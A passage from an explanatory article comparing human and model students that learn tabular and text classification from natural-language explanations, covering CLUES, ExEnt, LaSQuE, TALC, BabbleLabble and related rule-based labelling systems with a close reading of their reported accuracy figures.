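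The comparison with the earlier 55% is only indirect, though, because the tasks were different. The researchers wrote the explanations for nine of the 16 tasks, the small Wikipedia ones, so only seven had crowd teachers. Wei and colleagues note that ten of the 16 have fewer than ten test rows. These ten have most of the weight in the 70% if it is an average over tasks, but very little if it is an average over rows. The workers also labelled many rows of the same task, and Menon and colleagues point out that people can refine their understanding through such practice.

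For the same reasons, the students' 70% does not show that they outperformed the teachers, who averaged 64% on a different set of tasks. Nobody published the chosen teachers' own accuracy on these rows, so the gap between teachers and students can't be calculated. Researchers have mainly used the 70% as a human reference point for models. The best model in *LaSQuE* (Ghosh, Menon and Srivastava, 2022) scored 61.9% on the same 16 tasks.

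## Language models as students on the same classification tasks

The CLUES teachers knew that they were writing for an AI system, and Menon and colleagues tested several models as students. The researchers divided the 36 real tasks into 20 for training and 16 for testing. On the training tasks, a model saw the explanations and 70% of the labelled rows. On the test tasks, it saw the explanations but no labelled rows, so the test was zero-shot. A model could do well only if it had learned to follow explanations in general or already had some information about the subject. The researchers chose the best version of each model using only its scores on the training tasks.

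They started with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, in a version with about 125 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards. They wrote each row out as text, in pairs such as "odor | pungent". Each task has its own labels, so the model couldn't use a fixed list of answers as an ordinary classifier does. Instead, RoBERTa converted the row into one list of numbers and the name of each label, such as "poisonous", into another. Its answer was the label whose numbers best matched those of the row.

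The simplest way to add the explanations is to put them all into the same input as the row. Menon and colleagues tried this, and it did not improve accuracy on new tasks. They did not test why, but a likely reason is that every row of a task comes with the same explanations, so the text cannot distinguish one mushroom from another. The model could learn from the labels that foul odours go with "poisonous" and ignore the sentences, without losing accuracy until it met a new task. It also had only 20 sets of explanations from which to learn that the text was useful. The explanations may also have been too long, since the input could hold only 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the 31 sentences on travel insurance would take up nearly 500 if they were of average length.

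### From an explanation to a label

Menon and colleagues instead designed ExEnt, which compares the row with one explanation at a time. It starts from a RoBERTa model already trained to judge whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). ExEnt treats the row as the first sentence and the explanation as the second, and scores each of the three possibilities.

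ExEnt then turns these three scores into a score for each label. The label named in the explanation gets the entailment score. The other labels split the contradiction score equally, and all the labels split the neutral score equally. Suppose that "pungent mushrooms are poisonous" scores 2 for entailment, −1 for contradiction and 0.4 for neutral on a pungent mushroom. "Poisonous" then gets 2 + 0.2 = 2.2, and "edible" gets −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. To convert these to probabilities, ExEnt raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "poisonous" about 95%. If an explanation rules a label out, as in "not poisonous", ExEnt swaps the entailment and contradiction scores.

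When there are several explanations, ExEnt averages each label's scores before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the mushroom also has a smooth stalk, and the sentence about smooth stalks scores just as strongly for "edible". Both labels then average 0.7, and the model gives each a probability of 50%. It weights the two sentences equally, even if one is more reliable.

The neutral score makes no difference because it adds the same amount to every label, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between labels. On a two-label task, an irrelevant explanation therefore affects the result unless its entailment and contradiction scores are about equal.

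ExEnt also had help that the human students did not. For the real tasks, the researchers marked by hand which label each explanation mentions and whether it assigns that label or rules it out, so the model only had to judge whether the explanation fitted the row.

### What "usually" is worth

ExEnt has no separate step for words like "usually". Ghosh and colleagues added one in LaSQuE, which gives each such word a weight p between 0 and 1:

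score of the named label = p × entailment + (1 − p) × contradiction + neutral / number of labels

For the other labels, entailment and contradiction are swapped. An explanation without a quantifier has a weight of 1, while "usually" has a weight of 0.7, a value taken from *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2018). With the scores from the mushroom example, "pungent mushrooms are usually poisonous" gives totals of 1.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3 for "poisonous" and −0.7 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1 for "edible". The probability of "poisonous" falls from 95% to about 77%.

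The predicted probability depends on the entailment and contradiction scores as well as the weight p. On a two-label task, the difference between the labels' scores is (2p − 1) times the difference between the entailment and contradiction scores. If those two scores were twice as far apart, "usually" would give a predicted probability of 92%. "Often" starts with a weight of 0.5, which makes the difference between the labels zero, so the explanation has no effect. "Sometimes" and "frequently" both start at 0.3 and count against the label they accompany. For example, one crowd worker wrote that frequent flyers with high incomes "frequently take travel insurance", which at that weight would count as evidence that they don't.

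LaSQuE can adjust the weights it gives to words such as "always" and "likely" during training, and Ghosh and colleagues compared three ways of learning them. The first version started from the published values and the second from random ones. The third used only a ranking of the words, for instance that "always" is stronger than "likely", and its learned weights fell into three groups, above 0.95, around 0.7 and close to 0. The published list of weights does not include "most", which begins seven of the 31 sentences on travel insurance. If the researchers did not add it for the real tasks, LaSQuE treated "most" as if it meant "all".

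LaSQuE also replaces ExEnt's plain average across explanations with a weighted average and learns the weight for each explanation. On invented tasks, this raised accuracy from 46.0% to 50.7%, although the evidence for the difference is weak (p < 0.1).

### Tests with invented rules

When a model gets a crowd-taught task wrong, either the teacher or the student may be at fault. To separate the two, Menon and colleagues built CLUES-Synthetic, a set of 144 tasks in which a program generates random rows, labels them by a rule and turns the rule into a sentence, such as "If number of hands equal to 2, then foo". The models were trained on 96 tasks about birds, other animals and rainfall, and tested on 48 about basketball rankings and the suitability of bonds for investors. Knowing about basketball doesn't help, because the rules are arbitrary. On a two-label task with a single rule and no quantifier,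 the sentence determines the label of every row, so all the errors are the student's.

In relative terms, ExEnt was 11% more accurate than the models without its comparison step on the synthetic tasks and 18% more accurate on the real ones. Later figures from Ghosh and colleagues imply that ExEnt scored about 55% on the 16 real test tasks, so the 18% gain is about eight percentage points over a baseline near 47%.

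In a larger synthetic experiment, the researchers generated 100 tasks for each of 48 combinations of features and trained a separate model for each combination. Explanations helped most when they were simple if-then statements. They helped less when they joined conditions with "and" or "or", nested one condition inside another, or contained a negation. When they contained quantifiers, ExEnt did no better than RoBERTa without explanations, and Ghosh and colleagues found that it did worse on some combinations.

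The result for quantifiers needs care because the program also uses the quantifier to add noise. For a rule with "usually", it replaces the label at random 30% of the time. Even a perfect reader would be right on only about 70% of the rows of a two-label task with one rule, and with "often" the sentence gives no information. Explanations with quantifiers therefore contained less information about the labels. But noise does not explain why the gain from "usually" disappeared. LaSQuE also did better than ExEnt on the same tasks. Across all 48 combinations, ExEnt averaged 54.7%, while the three versions of LaSQuE scored 56.9% with random starting weights, 59.7% with the published ones and 59.9% with only the ranking.

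Some of the difficulty with negation seems to come from the order of training. LaSQuE's accuracy on the hardest negation tasks rose by 17 points when Ghosh and colleagues fixed the quantifier weights in advance and trained it on tasks without negations before harder ones. The same approach helped much less with nested conditions.

In a control experiment, Menon and colleagues shuffled the column names at test time, so that a row might read "hair: 8" and "legs: yes". ExEnt's accuracy on the synthetic tasks fell to 41.6%, about the same as random guessing (42.2%). ExEnt had therefore been using the link between names and values rather than the values alone. A more direct test of the explanations would keep the rows unchanged and replace the explanations with those from a different task.

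### Why 61.9% is no match for the teachers' 64%

LaSQuE did not beat the baselines when it was trained only on the 20 real tasks, which contain too few explanations for it to learn the quantifier weights and the classification together. Training it first on synthetic tasks brought its accuracy to 58.7% on the 16 real test tasks. Putting two-label tasks before those with more labels raised this to 61.9%. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with two much larger models trained to follow instructions, T0-3B (3 billion parameters) and FLAN-T5-XXL (11 billion).

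| Student | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, preprint of December 2022 | 49.2% | 52.6% |
| T0-3B, published version of July 2023 | 49.5% | 47.9% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 44.5% | 42.3% |
| LaSQuE | – | 61.9% |

Explanations helped T0-3B by 3.4 points in the preprint but hurt it by 1.6 in the published version. Ghosh and colleagues conclude from the later figures that both large models struggle to understand explanations about tables. The differences are too small to support much of a conclusion either way. If each of the 16 tasks counts equally, one row in one of the five-row Wikipedia tables accounts for 1.25 points of the overall average.

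LaSQuE's 61.9% and the crowd teachers' average of 64% allow only a weak, indirect comparison, so the two-point difference does not measure the gap between teacher and student. The teachers' average covers 27 crowd-taught tasks. The models trained on 20 of these and were tested on the other seven, plus nine tasks built from tiny Wikipedia tables. The researchers wrote the explanations for those nine, presumably more clearly than the crowd teachers would have. The models also received all the teachers' sentences together, about 11 per crowd-taught task, whereas a human student read only one teacher's. None of these papers gives a model one teacher's sentences and compares the result with that teacher's own score.

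ExEnt's results suggest that the tiny tables have a large effect on the average. Wei and colleagues tested ExEnt on six of the seven crowd-taught test tasks, leaving out the seventh because it has fewer than ten test rows, and it averaged 35.6%. It would need to have scored about 67% on the other ten tasks to average 55% over all 16. This estimate is rough because Wei and colleagues trained their own copy of ExEnt with different settings. Still, more than half of the 61.9% probably comes from tables so small that luck on a few rows could move the average by several points.

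Conflicting results for ExEnt also suggest that these averages are unstable. Menon and colleagues reported that first training ExEnt on synthetic tasks raised its accuracy to as much as 39% above that of RoBERTa without explanations. On a baseline of 47%, that would be about 65%, better than LaSQuE's best score. When Ghosh and colleagues tried the same thing, ExEnt's accuracy fell to 52.9%.

### Six tasks with crowd teachers

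The six tasks that Wei and colleagues used, each with between 115 and 398 test rows, are a better guide to learning from crowd workers. Their method, TALC, is designed to combine the explanations of several teachers when some are good and others bad. A base model, such as ExEnt, first labels every test row once for each explanation. TALC then uses the agreement among these answers to estimate how far to trust each explanation, without seeing any correct labels.

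This can work because accurate explanations tend to agree. On a balanced two-label task, two explanations that are each right 80% of the time and err independently agree on 68% of the rows, while an explanation no better than chance agrees with either of them on only half. But two explanations that are each wrong 80% of the time also agree on 68% of the rows, so the method relies on most of the answers being better than chance. This was false on travel insurance, where ExEnt scored below 50% with 25 of the 31 sentences.

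TALC raised ExEnt's average from 35.6% to 38.9%, while a simple majority vote among the explanations gave 36.0%. Some of TALC's gain may come from tuning, because Wei and colleagues searched for the best training settings separately for each task. If they chose those settings by test accuracy, a user without labelled rows could not do the same.

| Task | Most common label (inferred) | ExEnt | TALC with ExEnt | TALC with T0-3B | TALC with FLAN-T5-XXL |
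|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank notes | 55.3% | 46.9% | 49.7% | 44.7% | 43.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 67.7% | 32.8% | 41.1% | 67.7% | 56.8% |
| Cars | 71.7% | 10.7% | 16.5% | 71.7% | 26.6% |
| Contraception | 43.4% | 42.7% | 43.8% | 23.4% | 45.4% |
| Liver patients | 67.8% | 48.7% | 47.8% | 48.7% | 56.5% |
| Travel insurance | 65.8% | 31.9% | 34.2% | 65.8% | 72.6% |
| Average | 62.0% | 35.6% | 38.9% | 53.7% | 50.3% |

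Four of these tasks have two labels, the contraception task has three and the car task has four, so guessing uniformly at random would average about 43%. ExEnt and TALC with ExEnt both score below that, so the share recovered is negative as long as the teachers did better than chance. TALC with T0-3B is well above chance at 53.7%, but its individual scores look suspicious.

### Models that give every row the same label

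On tic-tac-toe, T0-3B scored 67.7% with all the explanations in one prompt, with a majority vote and with TALC. FLAN-T5-XXL and OPT-2.7B both scored 32.3% with all the explanations in one prompt. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if T0-3B always gave one label and the other two models always gave the other. "Positive" makes up 65.3% of the full data, so it could plausibly make up 67.7% of the test rows.

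The same pattern appears in other tasks. Scores of 65.8% and 34.2% recur on travel insurance, and 67.8% and 32.2% on liver patients. On contraception, the recurring scores of 43.4%, 33.2% and 23.4% add up to 100%. The match is most striking on the car task, where recurring scores of 71.7%, 22.3%, 3.8% and 2.3% correspond to 248, 77, 13 and 8 rows, which add up to exactly the 346 in the test set. Wei and colleagues did not publish the individual answers, so this isn't proof, but so many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. They do mention a "huge label imbalance" in ExEnt's predictions.

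If these scores are the shares of the labels, the majority-class baseline averages about 62%, assuming that the recurring 44.7% on bank notes is the share of the rarer label. No method in the table reaches that. Five of the six scores for TALC with T0-3B match the share of a single label, so its average mostly reflects which label it happened to predict on each task. T0-3B averaged 41.1% with all the explanations in one prompt, and TALC raised this by 12.6 points. The car task alone accounts for 11.3 of those points, because its score rose from 3.8% to 71.7%. The model had apparently switched from predicting a rare label to predicting the most common one, which requires no understanding of what makes a car acceptable.

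A test with labelled rows supports the same conclusion. When Wei and colleagues trained ExEnt further on four labelled rows from each task, its average rose to 53.3%. With 32 rows it reached 59.5%, still below the majority-class baseline. Even a few labelled rows also show the model which label is common, which the explanations rarely mention, so the gain does not establish that four examples teach the model more than all the teachers' sentences.

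A few results suggest real learning. FLAN-T5-XXL with TALC scored 72.6% on travel insurance, almost seven points above always guessing the most common label. ExEnt scored 77.1% when it used only one sentence, that most passengers who have not travelled abroad do not use travel insurance, but 31.9% when it averaged over all 31 sentences. One teacher had written something useful that the model could apply, but averaging it with worse advice lowered the score.

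### How much the wording mattered

ExEnt's scores with single sentences also show that it was sensitive to phrasing. Two sentences on travel insurance both claim that not being a frequent flyer indicates no insurance, and the only difference is that one begins "Frequently flyer" and the other "Frequent flyer". ExEnt scored 65.6% with the first and 29.6% with the second, though a human student would hardly notice the difference. Two other sentences make opposite claims, one that people who have travelled abroad are more likely to have insurance, and the other that people who have never travelled abroad are more likely to have it. ExEnt scored 34.2% with both, presumably because it answered "yes" for every passenger each time.

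To test whether misleading explanations could lower accuracy, Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the three explanations per task that worked best with ExEnt. TALC's average accuracy fell from 38.8% to 31.5%, so on at least some tasks the answers depended on what the explanations claimed. This is weak evidence that ExEnt uses the full explanation, because it receives the named label separately. Reversing that label reverses the scores even if the model makes little use of the rest of the sentence.

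On cars, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 21.4% when the labels were reversed. Wei and colleagues call this surprising, but a possible reason is that the teachers described only acceptable cars. Two of the best three sentences give conditions under which a car "will not be unacceptable". If most of the cars are unacceptable, as the large share of one label suggests, the reversed sentences push the model towards the right answer more often. A human student who read the original sentences could also have called too many cars acceptable.

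Filtering the explanations helped more than adding to them. TALC did best with only the top fifth of the sentences, ranked by their accuracy with ExEnt. Adding the worst sentence to the best three lowered its average by 1.5 points. But ranking by accuracy requires labelled rows, and anyone who has those could train on them directly. Wei and colleagues therefore also tried ranking by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Keeping the fifth with the lowest perplexity also worked well. Across all the explanations, however, those with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate, so perplexity is a doubtful way to choose a teacher.

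It is just as unclear whether a model should give more weight to explanations hedged with quantifiers such as "usually". LaSQuE gave them more weight than explanations without quantifiers on synthetic tasks (0.44 against 0.35), but TALC gave them less on real tasks (0.14 against 0.22). In the synthetic tasks, "usually" matches the true frequency by design, while a crowd worker who has seen 16 rows may write "usually" about a pattern that isn't there.

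Wei and colleagues also let ExEnt decline to answer when an explanation did not seem to apply, which in principle should stop irrelevant ones from interfering. Its average fell to 14.6% because it often gave no label at all. TALC recovered much of the loss, reaching 32.5%, but this was still worse than making the model answer every time.

### Newer models

The language models in these experiments date from 2019 to 2022. There seems to be no published score for a current model with the CLUES explanations. The benchmark's website, UNC Chapel Hill's *What is CLUES?*, lists only the original baselines and ExEnt. The current gap between crowd teachers and language models is therefore unmeasured, and the old scores are no reason to think current models would fail.

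Most recent work on tables does not use human teachers. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on small data sets, several from the same UCI repository. Given labelled rows, a fixed instruction and no tools, the model had to predict the labels of the remaining rows. This task measures learning from examples, so a poor result would not show that the model cannot follow a written rule.

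Other researchers have language models write the explanations. In *Harnessing LLMs Explanations to Boost Surrogate Models in Tabular Data Classification* (2025), a large model explains examples for a smaller one. In *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2024) had a model write ten rules for each label, based on a few labelled examples and its general knowledge. The model then turned the rules into code, and a simple formula combined them using weights fitted to the labelled examples. Across 13 data sets, this method performed about 10% better on average than earlier ones.

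The same procedure could take a crowd worker's sentences as input. Code applies "frequent flyer" the same way to every passenger, however the teacher phrased it, so using it would remove one of ExEnt's main weaknesses. The code would not correct a false claim about foreign travel or supply the missing rules for unacceptable cars. A fair test would need a no-explanation baseline, because a current model may have seen the UCI tables in training. The most informative test would give the model one teacher's sentences at a time and score it on the rows that teacher had to label.

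## Explanations converted into labelling rules

Before language models could write programs, researchers used semantic parsers to translate people's sentences into formal expressions that a computer could run. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) describes one such system, BabbleLabble, which several later systems built on. A person labels an example and gives the reason in a sentence, and the system turns that reason into a rule for labelling thousands of other examples.

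Most studies of systems that convert explanations into labelling rules did not measure the teachers' accuracy. They compared explanations with ordinary labels, so they show how many labels an explanation can replace, but not how large the accuracy gap is between teacher and student. The main exception is a 2018 experiment with coloured shapes.

### One sentence, step by step

In one BabbleLabble task, the student model predicts whether two people named in a news sentence are married. In a published example, the sentence names Joan Ridsdale and mentions when "her husband Gordon died". The teacher labels the pair as married and explains that the phrase "her husband" is within three words of the second person's name.

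The parser has 200 templates for common wordings. It turns this explanation into a rule that answers "married" if "her husband" occurs within three words of the second name, and otherwise gives no answer. The parser can skip words it doesn't recognise, and it returns every reading it finds, not only the most likely one.

Suppose the teacher had instead written that "her husband" comes right before person 2. "Right" could mean "immediately" or "to the right", so the parser would produce a rule for each meaning. A filter then runs both rules on the sentence the teacher was explaining. "Her husband" is to the left of Gordon, so the "to the right" rule doesn't label the pair as married, and the system discards that rule. Other filters remove rules that give every sentence the same label and rules that duplicate another rule. If several readings of one explanation survive, the system keeps the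 one that applies to the fewest sentences.

The surviving rule runs on 22,195 unlabelled pairs of names and assigns no label to most of them. It would correctly label Maria and Tom as married in "Maria and her husband Tom", but it would also wrongly label Anna and Tom as married in "Anna thanked her husband and Tom".

Rules from different explanations often conflict. BabbleLabble estimates each rule's accuracy from its agreement with the others, without using correct labels, much as TALC later did. If a rule that is right 80% of the time labels a pair "married" and one that is right 60% of the time labels it "not married", the odds that the pair is married are (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.6/0.4), or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%.

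Finally, a simple classifier (logistic regression) trains on these probabilities. Its inputs are the words and grammatical links around the two names, so it can learn patterns that no teacher mentioned.

### What thirty explanations achieved

Hancock and colleagues tested the system on three tasks, with 30 explanations for each. The first task was to identify married couples, using explanations drawn from 200 that ten graduate students had written. The second was to decide whether a medical abstract claims that a chemical causes a disease. Its explanations were existing programmed rules translated into English, so it tests the parser more than people's ability to explain. The third was to decide whether a kinase, a type of enzyme, affects a protein, using explanations written by experts with little programming experience.

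Only 8% of the pairs in the first task are married, so the majority-class baseline is 92%. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The baseline in the table is the score from always answering "yes", since always answering "no" scores 0. Always answering "yes" gives perfect recall and a precision equal to the share of positive cases.

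| Task | Always "yes" | 30 labels | 30 explanations | Labels with the nearest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 14.8 | 15.5 | 50.1 | 3,000 (41.8) and 10,000 (55.0) |
| Chemicals and diseases | 37.4 | 32.1 | 42.3 | 1,000 (41.9) and 3,000 (44.5) |
| Proteins and kinases | 36.1 | 39.3 | 47.3 | 150 (46.8) and 300 (51.0) |

The explanations were clearly better than the same number of labels. On chemicals and diseases, though, the student scored only five points higher than one that always answers "yes". Matching the student's score there took thousands of labels, as much because this classifier learned so little from labels as because the explanations were good.

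Hancock and colleagues describe the method as 5 to 100 times faster than labelling, but these factors are based on the numbers of explanations and labels, not the time they took to collect. An explanation took about as long to collect as two labels, so the actual speed-up is roughly half as large, from 2.5 times for proteins to at least 50 times for couples. The researchers also used between 773 and 2,796 labelled examples per task to choose the training settings. The students that learned from labels were tuned in the same way, but a user with only 30 explanations would not have these examples.

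### Why a perfect parser made no difference

Depending on the task, only 10% to 23% of the parser's rules were correct readings of the explanations. Filtering raised that share to between 84% and 89%. Removing the filters lowered the average F1 score from 46.6 to 31.2.

The researchers then replaced the parser's output with correct rules written by hand for each explanation. The average rose only to 46.8, so the student's misreading of explanations had barely lowered it. This was partly because the teachers had a list of the kinds of expression the parser could handle, and would have phrased their reasons accordingly.

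The explanations themselves were a bigger limitation. One teacher wrote that a pair was married because "husband" occurs right before person 1. Read correctly, this rule was only 13.6% accurate. Changing "person 1" to "person 2" raised its accuracy to 66.2%, presumably because a sentence usually names the wife before a phrase like "her husband Gordon". When the researchers tried changing one element of a correctly read rule, they found a more accurate rule 57% of the time. They searched on the test set, so some of these improvements may be due to chance. Still, the teachers seem to have pointed to useful evidence without stating the best rule for it.

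### How the classifier can outdo its rules

When Hancock and colleagues applied the combined rules directly to the test sentences, the average F1 score was 42.3. The classifier trained on the rules' output scored 46.6.

One reason is that the rules can't label a sentence that contains none of their phrases, but the classifier may still be able to. If sentences with "induced by" also tend to contain "could produce a", the classifier can learn the second phrase and use it where the first is missing. "Could produce a" was among its most heavily weighted features for chemicals and diseases, although none of those words appeared in the explanations.

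Training also averages out random mistakes. Suppose 100 sentences share a phrase that always indicates marriage, and the rules mislabel 20 of them at random. The classifier learns that the phrase goes with "married" 80% of the time, so it correctly labels all 100 sentences "married". Training does not remove systematic mistakes, like the one about Anna and Tom.

This does not mean the student beat its teacher. The person who wrote the "her husband" rule could read whole sentences and would presumably recognise many couples the rule misses.

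### Rules that match too little

People tend to describe the example in front of them in detail, and a detailed rule rarely fits other examples. In restaurant reviews, "the word price is directly preceded by fair" is a good reason to label a comment positive, but the rule misses "reasonable price" and even "a fair enough price".

*Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with NExT, a system that scores how well each sentence fits a rule, from 0 to 1. Words with similar meanings count as partial matches, and a word slightly farther away than the rule allows still earns part of the score. If two conditions joined by "and" score 0.9 and 0.8, the combined score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. On TACRED, a benchmark for finding relations such as "founder of" between two names, NExT scored 45.6 F1, compared with 23.3 for the rules alone and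 30.8 for a classifier trained on strict rules, as in BabbleLabble.

*Teaching Machine Comprehension with Compositional Explanations* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to SQuAD, a benchmark in which the student must find the answer to a question in a passage. One teacher explained why "Saturday, 2 February" answers the question of when Queen Victoria's funeral was held. Among other conditions, "funeral" had to appear no more than three words before "held", and "on" had to come directly before the answer. For a new question, the system replaces "funeral" and "held" with the matching words, such as "Brazelton" and "killed". In the new passage, these are five words apart. The penalty for exceeding the limit is ¼ × ((5 − 3)/(3 + 1))², or 6.25%, so the match still scores 93.75%.

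Rules made from 52 explanations answered 766 questions by exact match and another 2,329 by approximate match. ALBERT-base, a small language model, scored 59.8 F1 when trained on these answers. F1 here measures the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. Its score rose to 71.8 when it also learned from its own guesses on the remaining questions and trained jointly with the matching rules.

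Ye and colleagues measured how much the rules' imperfections lowered the student's score. ALBERT-base scored 58.1 when trained only on the exact matches, 64.3 when trained on the same questions with correct answers, and 71.4 when trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions with correct answers. Wrong answers therefore lowered the score by about six points. The rules' tendency to select similar questions lowered it by another seven, a loss that can occur even when every rule is right.

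### Explanations as features

Explanations can also be converted into features, with a classifier learning from labelled examples how much weight to give each one. *Joint Concept Learning and Semantic Parsing from Natural Language Explanations* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2017) does this for seven kinds of email, including meeting requests and reminders to oneself, using 235 statements written by crowd workers. For example, the statement that messages to friends sometimes have jpg attachments becomes a check for a jpg file, and the classifier learns from ten labelled emails how much the result matters.

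This student averaged 59.8 F1, against 48.7 for the best student that used only the text of the emails. With correct readings of all the statements it scored 64.1, so misreading lowered the score more here than in BabbleLabble. The parser had to learn from the ten labels which readings were useful, and it read only 30% of the statements exactly right. It could not have read about a quarter of them correctly in any case, such as one about emails from "weird addresses". The workers took a quiz, which the researchers used only to exclude those with low scores.

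*ExpBERT* (Murty, Koh and Liang, 2020) dropped the parser. It paired each sentence with each explanation and fed the pairs to BERT, a language model that had been trained to judge whether one text implies another. BERT turned each pair into 768 numbers, and a classifier learned from labelled examples to predict labels from these numbers. Explanations could therefore use general knowledge that is hard to express as a rule about words and distances, such as the fact that married couples go on honeymoons.

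On the married-couples task, ExpBERT scored 63.5, compared with 52.9 without explanations. When the researchers ran the same explanations through BabbleLabble's parser and used the results as features, the score was only 53.6. So BabbleLabble's success with a simple parser depended on teachers writing simple sentences.

Murty and colleagues also replaced the words in the explanations with random ones. The score was still 56.4, so about a third of the improvement on this task did not depend on what the explanations meant. On the chemicals and diseases task, the real explanations added 2.7 points and random words added nothing.

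### The worth of an explanation in labels

| Study and task | Explanations | Labels needed for the same score | Labels saved per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, couples | 30 | 3,000–10,000 | 100–330 |
| Hancock and colleagues, diseases | 30 | 1,000–3,000 | 33–100 |
| Hancock and colleagues, proteins | 30 | 150–300 | 5–10 |
| Wang and colleagues, TACRED | 170 | about 2,500 | 15 |
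| Ye and colleagues, SQuAD | 26 | 1,100 | 42 |
| Murty and colleagues, couples | 40, plus 2,000 labels | 22,000 | 500 |
| Murty and colleagues, TACRED | 128, plus 23,000 labels | 68,000 | 350 |

Estimates of how many labels an explanation is worth range from 5 to 500, too widely for any single figure to apply to explanations in general. Each added label helps less than the one before, so an explanation looks most valuable when compared with a student that already has thousands of labels. Labels are also less informative when one answer is rare. In the couples task, thirty random pairs contain only two or three married couples, while a single explanation can supply a phrase that finds hundreds.

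Unusable explanations also take time to collect. Ye and colleagues report that collecting 26 explanations took 65 minutes, a twelfth of the time needed for 1,100 plain answers. But they collected 2,065 explanations in all and accepted 570, of which the system could parse only 130 that also gave the right answer on their own example. At that rate, 26 usable explanations would require about 410 attempts and 17 hours, compared with 13 hours for the plain answers. Counting only accepted explanations gives about five hours, which still saves time, but far less than twelvefold.

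A better student also needs fewer labels to match one trained with rules. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used RoBERTa as the student and rules that people had written as code. On four of six older benchmarks, a student trained only on labels needed fewer than 200 to match one trained on both labels and rules. It needed more than 1,000 on two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types and Amazon reviews into 31 categories. For unfair contract terms, one of the researchers, who was studying law, wrote rules after looking at 24 examples, and the student without them never caught up using the labels available. As labels were added, expert rules therefore stayed useful longest on tasks with many categories or a specialised subject.

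### An experiment that scored the teachers

The 2018 work by Srivastava and colleagues, which supplied LaSQuE's quantifier weights, tested teachers, human students and a model on the same kind of items. Their method treats a statement as a claim about frequency. "Emails that I reply to are usually important" becomes a constraint that about 70% of the emails with replies are important, while "I usually reply to important emails" means that about 70% of the important emails have replies. The model repeatedly estimates labels for unlabelled examples so that they roughly satisfy all the constraints, then fits a classifier to those estimates.

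The researchers made 50 tasks in which shapes differed in features such as size, colour and border. Thirty crowd workers studied labelled shapes and wrote an average of 4.3 statements per task. These workers then took a quiz on new shapes, and other workers took the same quiz using only the statements.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best possible classifier | 83.1% |
| Teachers | 80.2% |
| Model student, statements only | 75.1% |
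| Classifier trained on 8 labels, no statements | 73.7% |
| Human students, statements only | 73.4% |
| Random guessing | 52.4% |

Compared directly with their teachers, the model scored 5.1 points lower and the human students 6.8 points lower, close to the 5.3-point gap that Chopra and colleagues found in free chat. The model recovered 82% of the teachers' advantage over chance, and the human students recovered 76%. Srivastava and colleagues do not say which guessing rule gives their chance level of 52.4%, but these shares would be almost the same with chance at 50%. The teachers scored only three points below the best possible score, so more accuracy was lost between teacher and student than between the data and the teacher.

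The model did significantly better than the human students, which Srivastava and colleagues suggest may be due to the students' fatigue. The model also had the advantage of seeing unlabelled shapes, which the students could not. The data suited the classifier too, because it computes a weighted sum of features. That is the best possible method when each feature is generated independently given the label, as in this experiment, but real tasks rarely meet this condition.

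Most of the benefit came from knowing whether each feature counted for or against a label. When the researchers rounded every quantifier to "always" or "never", the model still scored 67.9%, more than two thirds of the way from chance to its full score. Dawes's equal-weight formulas worked for a similar reason. Distinguishing words like "usually" from "always" added the remaining seven points.

### Writing rules or labelling examples

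In *Man vs. Machine* (1999), long before BabbleLabble, Brill and Ngai compared people who write rules directly with a program that learns from labels. They gave 11 members of a university course 25,000 words of text with the simple noun phrases marked, such as "the tall man", and asked them to write rules that would find such phrases in new text. On average, they spent six hours and wrote 36 rules. The best person's rules scored 88.4 F1. The program, which learned its own rules from the same text, scored 89.0, and 92.0 with eight times as much text.

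The people fell behind the program on rare patterns. For types of phrase that appeared at least six times in the training text, the top three people found 93.5% and the program found 93.7%. For rarer types, those three found 54.8% and the program found 62.8%. A machine can easily learn hundreds of rules that each correct a few errors, but few people have the patience to write them. People had better judgement in one odd case, where the program treated "1 3/8 to 51 1/2", from a report on share prices, as a single noun phrase and none of the participants' rules did.

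In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, Ngai and Yarowsky compared annotation with rule writing. Seven people marked noun phrases in sentences that were hard for the program, while 17 others wrote rules. Annotation gave better results for the same amount of time, even though the comparison included all seven annotators but only the six best rule writers. The annotators' scores ranged from 83.9 to 92.9. Ngai and Yarowsky treat these scores as an upper limit for a program trained on the annotators' work, but a program could exceed them if the annotators' mistakes were random.

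Explanations were the better use of time in BabbleLabble, but the tasks differ in how much a label contains. Marking the noun phrases in a sentence requires a decision about every word, whereas a BabbleLabble label is a single yes or no about a pair of names. The rule writers' programs were also tested directly, without a classifier to fill the gaps between their rules.

### What replaced the parsers

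Language models gradually took over both translating explanations and writing rules. In *Teach me how to Label*, Papanikolaou (2021) trained the language model T5 to turn descriptions into Python labelling functions. The best version matched the reference code exactly only about 5% of the time, although code that differs from the reference can still do the same job.

Later systems often worked without human explanations. In *The ALCHEmist* (2024), ten programs written by a language model labelled text messages about as well as 73 human-written functions, and covered more of the messages. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) also used code-writing models to produce labelling functions. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) prompts a language model to find keywords and text patterns in labelled sentences, with at most ten per rule.

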